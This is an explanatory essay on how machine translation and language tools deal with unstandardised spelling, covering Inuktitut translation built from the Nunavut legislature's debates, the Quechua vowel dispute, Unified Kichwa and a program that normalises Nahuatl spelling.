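Three years earlier, Microsoft had built an Inuktitut translator without a shared spelling. The company needed text in both Inuktitut and English, and Nunavut had an unusual amount of it because its legislature publishes its debates in both languages. The territory separated from the Northwest Territories in 1999, and about 85 per cent of its people are Inuit.

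*The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0* (Joanis, Knowles and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at Canada's National Research Council and the US Army Research Laboratory matched the Inuktitut and English versions of the legislature's debates sentence by sentence. The legislature supplied files covering 687 days of debate up to June 2017, which yielded about 1.3 million sentence pairs, more than 40 times as many as a complete Bible would provide. A program matched the sentences, and two first-language speakers from the Pirurvik Centre, an Inuit language organisation, matched six days of debate by hand so that the team could check the program's accuracy. The corpus has an open licence, so anyone may train models on it.

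The debates differ from ordinary speech. Members repeat themselves so much that removing repeats of earlier sentence pairs cut the test days by an average of 44 per cent. The Inuktitut text leans towards the forms of north Baffin Island. When a member speaks a variety that other members can't follow, an interpreter puts it into Inuktitut, and the interpreter's words go into the record.

Microsoft's Inuktitut translator began when Dean Wells, the Nunavut government's chief information officer, asked the company for help. The government's own online translation service would not work with the computer systems installed in 2020. Microsoft launched Inuktitut in syllabics in January 2021, using language data it had obtained with the government's help (Microsoft, 2021). Patar (2021) reported in *Microsoft adds Inuit language to translation app* that Inuktitut speakers had volunteered to check the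 accuracy of the translations. Nunavut's languages commissioner, Karliin Aariak, welcomed the translator as a good starting point.

In February 2022 Microsoft added Inuinnaqtun, the mother tongue of fewer than 600 people, and Inuktitut in Roman letters (*Introducing Inuinnaqtun and Romanized Inuktitut*, 2022). It did not add the Inuvialuit or Labrador dialects. Microsoft and the government later made two synthetic voices, Siqiniq and Taqqiq, that read text aloud.

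Unlike in the Mapudungun case, a government answerable mainly to Inuit asked for the tool, and its staff helped build it. But the volunteers were unpaid, and Microsoft owns the product they improved. The director of Nunavut's translation bureau wanted to keep sending the company examples. These will help Inuit only as long as Microsoft keeps the service running.

### How good the translator is

The government promoted the translator to its own staff with a user guide and a short course, and they can use it inside Word and PowerPoint. According to Microsoft's promotional account of the project (2022), the government wanted it because up to five translators needed about two months for a 300-page document, and hospitals could not always find an interpreter for elders who spoke only Inuktut. Microsoft also acknowledges that the translator handled official documents better than everyday conversation.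 That makes it better suited to the office than the hospital, where a mistake could also do more harm. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use it.

In *BYOL*, Microsoft's researchers compared the translator with a newer system of their own and with OpenAI's GPT-5, which they gave five example translations. The scores below, for translation from English into Inuktitut, run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words and phrases match a human translation.

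| Text | Microsoft's translator | GPT-5 | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's debates | 17.2 | 6.6 | 21.1 |
| News articles | 6.9 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Children's books | 8.6 | 4.9 | 14.8 |

These numbers make the translator look worse than it is. As with word error rates, one wrong ending makes a whole word count as wrong, and Inuktitut words are long. The legislature's debates take 17.3 million words in English and 8.1 million in Inuktitut. Microsoft's translator averaged 29.2 from Inuktitut into English and 11.9 in the other direction. When the researchers compared characters as well as words, the scores were much closer, at 48.5 and 43.5. In the table, though, the translator's score still falls by more than half from debates to news. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models probably do better.

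Human ratings confirm the difference between debates and news. Knowles and Lo (2022), in *Test Set Sampling Affects System Rankings*, analysed a 2020 competition between research systems, which Microsoft did not enter. Fluent speakers at the Pirurvik Centre rated each translation from 0 to 100. On the legislature's debates, the best system averaged 89.9 and the human translation 88.1. The systems may have scored so well partly because the human version is often a transcript of live interpreting, which is rarely as exact as a written translation. On news stories, the human translation averaged 90.3 and no system scored above 77.7. A civil servant may therefore get a usable machine draft of a committee report, but a draft of a news story will need much more correction.

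### Whether software needed a single system

Software did not need a single script. Joanis and colleagues trained one translation model on syllabics and another on the same text, which a program had converted to Roman letters. Both scored 35.0 when translating the test debates into English. Google and Microsoft each offer both scripts, and the synthetic voices can help people who speak Inuktitut but can't read it.

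The researchers had more trouble with old fonts. Before Unicode included syllabics, typists in the legislature used a font that drew syllabics in place of ordinary letters and digits. When a program extracted the text without the font, ᓄᓇᕗᑦ ("Nunavut") came out as "kNK5". The team had to check the font of every piece of text and convert the affected text back to syllabics. Unicode solved this problem without anyone having to write differently.

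Some dialects were hard to type in syllabics, as the Natsilik characters show, but this is a much weaker reason to give up syllabics now than it was in 2011. Conversion tools also help people whom a single script would exclude. An elder's family can convert a Roman text into syllabics, and a teenager can do the reverse, though someone then has to restore the capital letters. Elders without a device or a helper still need texts printed in both scripts.

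Converters can't change the dialect, and the translator may standardise Inuktut more than ITK ever proposed. If the training text is mostly in north Baffin dialect, the translator will tend to produce north Baffin forms for everyone. ITK spent eight years discussing whether the Inuvialuit should have to write *ts* for *ch*, but nobody held a comparable discussion about which dialect should dominate the translator, because that depended on which dialects the legislature's interpreters and transcribers used. A government that publishes in several dialects could correct this by supplying more text in the underrepresented ones, which would cost far more than adding an alphabet.

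Speakers outside Nunavut also had no say in the release of the text. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026), Ali Mehdi, a senior director at the Nunavik company Heritage Lab, complains that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in gibberish because its Inuit data was taken without consent. OpenAI has not explained where its Inuktitut came from. If some of it came from the debates, the licence allowed that, and an elected legislature had supplied them. But Nunavik is in Quebec, and its people don't vote for that legislature.

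Heritage Lab has made an Inuktitut translation tool with community members, and Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit, is developing another for learners. Both developers can use the legislature's debates for free. Microsoft's researchers used children's books and news articles for their newer system. These texts are closer to what learners need, but the researchers list them as internal. The Government of Nunavut supported the collection of new Inuktitut–English text for that project and could ask for the same material to be made available to Inuit developers.

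## Unified spelling for Quechua and Nahuatl

Quechua writers in Peru have argued since the 1980s about whether native Quechua words need the letters *e* and *o*. Nahuatl, which the Aztecs spoke and about 1.65 million people in Mexico speak today, has several competing spelling systems. Developers would like one system for each language, because a program treats two spellings of a word as two different words.

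Quechua is a group of closely related languages with more than ten million speakers, from Colombia to Argentina. Peru made it an official language alongside Spanish in 1975. According to *Disputed Issues in Quechua*, the education ministry chose an alphabet with five vowels that year, then switched to three in 1985. The Academia Mayor de la Lengua Quechua, founded in 1953 and based in Cusco, uses five vowels.

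### The linguists' case for three vowels

Everyone agrees that Quechua speakers pronounce *e* and *o*, and even *Three Vowels or Five?*, a guide that argues for the official spelling, acknowledges it. But these sounds appear in native words almost only near *q*, a sound like *k* made further back in the mouth. The *q* shifts a nearby *i* towards *e* and a nearby *u* towards *o*, so the speaker is not choosing between two vowels. Similarly, English speakers pronounce the *p* in "pin" with a puff of air and the *p* in "spin" without one, but nobody wants a separate letter for each.

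| Meaning | Three vowels | Five vowels |
|---|---|---|
| nose | sinqa | senqa |
| mountain | urqu | orqo |
| lazy | qilla | qella |
| moon | killa | killa |

Peruvian linguists argued that an alphabet should have one letter for each sound that can distinguish words. A native speaker who reads *sinqa* will say *senqa* without being told to. They also pointed out that spelling rarely matches pronunciation exactly. In Cusco, for example, people pronounce the Spanish word *acto* ("act") as *ajto*, but nobody proposes changing its spelling.

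The linguists' best evidence comes from places that have lost the *q*. *The Andean Three-Vowel System* (Adelaar 2014) describes how "tree" was once *qiru*, pronounced *qeru*, and "tooth" was *kiru*. In Ecuador *q* became *k*, the *e* sound disappeared, and both words are now *kiru*. If *e* had been a separate vowel, speakers would probably have kept it to tell the two words apart. *Las innumerables vocales del quechua* also concludes, from acoustic measurements in Cusco and listening tests in Ayacucho, that the language has three vowels that people pronounce in many ways.

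However, linguists at the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a missionary organisation that translates the Bible, found native words with *e* or *o* in several varieties, including some pairs that differ only in that vowel. A few local varieties may therefore need five vowels, even if most do not.

### The academy and the teachers

Villasante Ortiz (1987), in *El alfabeto quechua y el primer congreso de academias*, gave ten reasons, on the academy's behalf, for writing Quechua with five vowels. The most important are that people should write as they speak, that children who also learn Spanish should not have to learn two sets of vowel rules, and that Quechua writers have used five vowels since the first dictionaries in the sixteenth century. Of the more than fifty dictionaries he counted, 98 per cent used five.

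The early friars' spellings are weaker evidence for a five-vowel Quechua alphabet than Villasante Ortiz thought. He trusted the friars because they had heard people who spoke only Quechua, but they spoke Spanish, which has five vowels, and would naturally have written down the distinctions they knew from Spanish. He also claimed that more than eight million people who spoke only Quechua used the five-vowel alphabet, although few of them could have read any alphabet.

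Another of the academy's arguments concerns *qella* ("lazy"). Hornberger and King (1998), in *Authenticity and Unification in Quechua Language Planning*, explain that the academy's members had long followed a rule that *e* and *o* go with *q*, while *i* and *u* go with *k*. Under that rule, changing the *e* in *qella* to *i* also changes the *q* to *k*, which produces *killa* ("moon"). This describes well how the members had learned to write, but the problem does not arise in the official spelling, *qilla*, which keeps the *q*.

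The point about Spanish is much stronger. Most people who read Quechua learned to read in Spanish first, and they find *senqa* easier because they already know what *e* stands for. Villasante Ortiz reported that teachers, parents and pupils in the Puno region, where schools had tried three vowels, were completely dissatisfied. He was hardly neutral, but some teachers in Peru and Ecuador struggle to read the official textbooks because they learned other letters. Neither side bases its argument on a comparison of how quickly children learn to read with each alphabet, which would have been more useful than another dictionary count.

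Pride is also involved. People in the Andes mock Quechua speakers for *motosidad*, the mixing up of *e* and *i* or *o* and *u* in Spanish. Adelaar thinks this mockery probably leads some speakers to regard a five-vowel language as more developed and to look for proof that Quechua has five vowels. When a professor tells such a person that Quechua "has only three vowels", it can sound like the same insult.

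Not all native speakers side with the academy against the professors. Carrasco Quispe, a native speaker who wrote with five vowels until he studied linguistics, asks what scientific authority the academy has, given that it grew out of a cultural centre that mainly organised Cusco's annual Inti Raymi festival. *Disputed Issues in Quechua* describes the academy's branches in Cusco and in Cochabamba, Bolivia, as largely self-appointed. Both complaints are fair, but a linguistics degree does not give anyone the right to choose a people's spelling either.

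### A congress that could not agree on its own vote

In February 1987 a congress of Quechua and Aymara academies met in Cusco to settle the matter. Its working group on the alphabet asked each delegation for its view. According to the official record, *Primer Congreso de la Lengua Quechua y Lengua Aymara* (1987), the group's secretary reported a tie, several delegates disputed this, and the group's members resigned in front of the full congress. Villasante Ortiz says instead that the group's leaders walked out because most delegations disagreed with them. The congress's board then took over and held a vote, and the delegations voted 25 to one for five vowels.

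Some supporters of three vowels had probably changed sides or stopped taking part between the tie and the 25-to-one result. Villasante Ortiz said that only another congress could overturn the decision, but the ministry kept its three-vowel spelling.

Hornberger and King call the Quechua-speaking population an "invisible" interest group. Linguists tended to call them peasants, academy members to call them indigenous people, and the missionary linguists to call them speakers, readers or users. Most Quechua speakers had no delegation. By contrast, speakers requested the South Sámi standard, and a committee elected by Sámi organisations took the final vote.

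### Unified Kichwa in Ecuador

Ecuador's Quechua, called Kichwa or Quichua, has lost the sounds that Peruvians argue about, so there was much less dispute there over how to spell the vowels. Kichwa organisations and linguists agreed on a unified variety in the early 1980s, and schools began to teach it. The unified variety covers vocabulary and grammar as well as spelling, and generally uses native or newly coined words instead of Spanish loans.

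Hornberger and King studied the reception of Unified Quichua in Saraguro, in the southern highlands, where most people now mainly speak Spanish. Younger, better-educated people had learned Unified Quichua, while older people and those in remoter places spoke the local variety, which people there call "authentic Quichua". Young people who learn the language to talk with their grandparents may therefore find that they have learned a variety their grandparents don't speak. Hornberger and King note that no linguistic test can show which variety is authentic, but the label still matters because it implies that Unified Quichua is artificial.

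Software can add to this pressure. *Killkan* (2024) presents a set of Kichwa recordings for training speech recognisers, with transcripts in the standard spelling. The team warns that a recogniser trained on it might become "an implicit force" pushing people towards standard Kichwa, which could help literacy but reduce variety. Several native speakers in Quito welcomed the project, though the team notes that this does not mean every speaker should welcome it.

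A project for Gondi, a language of central India, shows how a compromise can fail even when people ask for one. Speakers overwhelmingly wanted Gondi to remain a single language, and most of those consulted preferred a standard that drew on the most widely used dialects. A team then built a dictionary app on that principle to help teachers who spoke no Gondi talk with pupils who spoke only Gondi. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022) reports that the result was promoted as everyone's language and "became nobody's language". A child who knows only the local word for water gets no help from a dictionary that lists another village's word. The team concluded that a thesaurus listing all the words might have worked better. The dictionary was more useful for training a translation model.

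### Why developers want one spelling

Spelling normalisation means converting texts in several spellings into one, usually by program. A Quechua corpus will almost inevitably contain both *senqa*, from the older dictionaries, and *sinqa*, from official schoolbooks. If each appears 50 times, a simple system has 50 examples of each spelling instead of 100 examples of one word. This hardly matters in English, which has so much text, but in a language with a few thousand translated sentences, many words appear only once or twice to begin with. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of a writing standard among the main obstacles to building datasets for Indonesia's local languages.

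Spelling variation distorts translation scores as well as word error rates. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages with Multilingual Transfer Learning*, Chen and Abdul-Mageed (2022) trained systems to translate from Spanish into ten indigenous languages. One was Aymara, a neighbour of Quechua with about 1.7 million speakers, for which they had only 6,531 training pairs. For a test sentence meaning "Our home in Concord has 30,000 acres and lots of animals", the human translator used *ukhamarac* (roughly "and also") and the system wrote *ukhamarak*. These count as the same word, because some Aymara writers don't consistently distinguish *c* from *k*. But *ukhamarak*, alone or with endings, appeared 489 times in the training data and *ukhamarac* never did, so the system could not have learned the spelling that the test required.

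BLEU, the usual score for translation, counts exact matches of words and short runs of words. Three of the ten words in the system's sentence (*Concord*, *nanakan* and *walja*) also appear in the human version, but no two neighbouring words match. If the translator had written *ukhamarak*, a change of one letter, four words would match, and so would the pair *ukhamarak walja*. Chen and Abdul-Mageed also used a score that compares strings of letters, which gives credit for the other eight letters of the word.

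This is a problem with the test more than with the translation. A unified spelling would fix it, but so would a list of accepted variants or a second human translation. The system's very low score for Aymara also had other causes, one being that the translator had written the numeral 30000 out in words.

### A program that rewrites Nahuatl

Mexico recognises 30 varieties of Nahuatl, and people have written the language in Roman letters since the sixteenth century. The sound *w* alone has appeared as *hu*, *uh*, *u*, *v* and *w*, among others. In *A Symbolic Perl Algorithm for the Unification of Nahuatl Word Spellings* (2025), Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues present a program that converts these spellings into one. They point out that the different spellings are mainly a problem for machines and do not stop speakers and writers from understanding each other.

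The program contains about 35 letter-replacement rules, drawn up with a Nahuatl specialist on the team. One rule changes *hu* before a vowel to *w* and another changes *qu* to *k*, so *huehuetque* ("elders") becomes *wewetke*. Others change *c*, *ç* and *z* to *s* before *i* or *e*. A few apply to single words, such as *ahmo* and *ajmo* ("not"), which both become *amo*. Some words still have two spellings after the rules are applied. The old spelling *çioatl* ("woman") becomes *sioatl*, but the more common *cihuatl* would become *siwatl*.

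The team applied the program to a corpus of more than six million words and other tokens, then trained small models on the text before and after conversion. These models give each word a list of numbers based on the words around it, so words with similar meanings should get similar lists. To test the models, the researchers asked 27 native speakers to rank five words by closeness of meaning to a given Nahuatl word, and repeated this for 23 Nahuatl words, each with its own five. They then compared the models' rankings with the speakers' rankings.

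The score, Kendall's tau, is 1 for a perfect match, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for the reverse order. Five words form ten pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by ten. The best small model scored 0.362 on the original texts and 0.469 on the converted ones. That is a gain of about 30 per cent, but it amounts to putting about 7.3 pairs in the right order instead of about 6.8.

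| Model | Word test | Sentence test |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, original spellings | 0.362 | 0.373 |
| Best small model, one spelling | 0.469 | 0.487 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.644 | 0.566 |
| Gemini (2.0 for words, 2.5 for sentences) | 0.696 | 0.653 |

The second test used 30 sentences, each with five others to rank, and produced a similar gain. But the best model also benefited from the removal of four very common words, so the spelling may not account for all of the gain. The same is true of a more striking result in the word test, where one type of model nearly tripled its score, from 0.171 to 0.496, after the team had also deleted repeated phrases and two common words. Conversion did not help every model, and one fell from 0.293 to 0.212. With only 23 words in the test, differences of this size may partly be due to chance.

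The gain is probably real, since most of the models improved in both tests. But the tests measure whether a program can judge similarity of meaning, an ability that may help a search engine. They do not show how much a single spelling would improve machine translation or speech recognition.

### What conversion loses

Nahuatl has long and short vowels, and the difference can change a word's meaning. Writers sometimes mark a long vowel by doubling it, as in *meetztli* ("moon"), compared with *metztli* ("leg"). One of the program's rules reduces every doubled vowel to a single one, so both words become *metstli*. The program's designers list long and short vowels as separate sounds of the language. Dropping the distinction does little harm in a search engine, since many writers never mark it, but would be a poor choice for a textbook.

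Converting the spelling also removes evidence of dialect. Someone who writes *ajmo* for "not" may be showing how people in her region say it, but a linguist could not use the converted corpus to find out where people say *ajmo*. The conversion is irreversible because an *s* in the new text could have been *c*, *ç*, *z* or *s* in the old one.

Normalising also means taking a side when communities haven't agreed on a spelling. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) makes this point about Kurdish, which different communities write in Arabic, Latin or Cyrillic letters under different governments. No institution has the authority to rank these standards. The speech project under review chose between them by rule, without telling users in either its paper or its code. Anyone building a Quechua tool makes the same kind of choice between *senqa* and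 *sinqa*, and could at least tell users about it.

These choices matter more once a tool produces text. A program that writes only *sinqa* teaches its users that spelling, much as Windows favoured one Mapuche alphabet. Wright and colleagues, who work on Lakota manuscripts, similarly warn that language technology can entrench outside standards at the expense of a community's autonomy. In Peru the standard comes from the national education ministry, which many Quechua speakers in Cusco would also consider an outsider.

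### Standards in Meta's and Google's translators

Meta discussed the problem in an appendix to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system for about 200 languages. The appendix separates languages with a central body that most people recognise, such as an academy or a ministry, from those with "distributed" standards. In the first group, developers can give the body's grammars and dictionaries to the people who prepare the data, although the system also learns from web text that ignores the official rules. In the second, several bodies give conflicting advice, much of the community rejects the official body, or variants have grown up without one. Quechua in Peru clearly belongs in the second group.

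For such languages, Meta had to write guidelines for its translators and annotators. The appendix acknowledges that this may favour one variant and that some groups might feel left out or "forced to comply with standards that feel alien to them". It proposes adding the missing variants later, which should take relatively little data because training on one variant helps with closely related ones, and programs can convert some spellings automatically.

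The appendix openly describes the risk, and the remedy is technically sound, but it does not specify who chooses the first variant or who pays for the second. Meta's test set contains only Ayacucho Quechua. Cusco Quechua has extra consonants, which its writers mark with an apostrophe or an *h*. "Bread" is *t'anta* in Cusco and *tanta* in Ayacucho. A Cusco reader would probably understand *tanta* from context, but the word means "gathering" in Cusco, and a child would learn the wrong spelling.

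Google Translate supported none of Chen and Abdul-Mageed's ten languages when they ran their tests. In May 2022 it added Quechua, Aymara and Guarani, using a method that learns from text in each language without translated sentence pairs. The spelling of its Quechua must therefore depend heavily on which texts Google collected. Google offers two scripts for Inuktut but only one "Quechua" option. It does not seem to have explained which variety or vowel system that option follows, or whether it consulted the ministry, the academy or anyone else.

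### Tools that do not need to choose

A tool can accept every spelling and write in whichever one the user prefers, as the Mapuche converter and ITK's Inuktut converter do for their alphabets. This would be fairly easy for the Quechua vowels. To convert three-vowel spelling to five-vowel spelling, the program would change *i* to *e* and *u* to *o* near a *q*, even if a consonant such as *n* or *r* comes between them. So *sinqa* becomes *senqa*, *urqu* becomes *orqo*, and *killa* stays the same.

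Some cases would need a decision. Speakers pronounce *purinqa* ("he or she will walk") with either *i* or *e*, and educators in Cusco cite this as evidence that the linguists' rule is arbitrary. To convert five vowels to three, the program also needs a list of Spanish loans, since both systems generally keep *e* and *o* in those. Without the list, it would turn *mesa* ("table") into *misa* ("mass"). A few days' work with people from both camps would probably solve most of these problems.

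Converting between regions is much harder. A program can turn Cusco's *t'anta* into *tanta* by deleting the apostrophe, but in the other direction it needs a dictionary and some understanding of the sentence to determine whether *tanta* means "bread", "gathering" or "worn out", which Cusco spells in three different ways. Differences in vocabulary add to the difficulty. Aji and colleagues note that Javanese speakers in western and central Java say *ora* for "not" while those in the east say *gak*, a difference that spelling reform would not remove.

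The other option is to normalise only inside the system. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect collections with the help of language models, recommends keeping the original spelling permanently and storing the normalised version separately, with a record of how the builders produced it. Its example is Arabic, where writers spell the same dialect word in several ways and researchers have designed a common spelling for computers to use. A search for *senqa* in such an archive would also find *sinqa*, but each text would keep its author's spelling. A second copy of a text takes little space, so there is little reason to discard the original. A machine translation system would still have to choose a spelling to show its users.

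It is unclear whether recent models need a single spelling. In the Nahuatl tests, Gemini and Claude beat the small models by a wide margin, although nobody had unified the spelling in Gemini's and Claude's training text for this purpose. Models released since June 2025 would probably do even better. But several other large models, including Llama, did worse than the small model trained on converted text. The researchers suspect that the large models may have drawn on French or English dictionaries, which would help more with single words than with sentences. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of spelling, because the large models learned from far more text in other languages.

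Smaller systems offer some further evidence. The model that reads Lakota manuscripts performed as well with two spellings as with one, and the Inuktitut translation systems scored the same in syllabics as in Roman letters, though each used only one script. Nobody seems to have compared a current model's results on the same Quechua sentences written with three vowels and with five. That experiment would be easy to run, and it would show whether developers still have a technical reason to prefer one side's alphabet.
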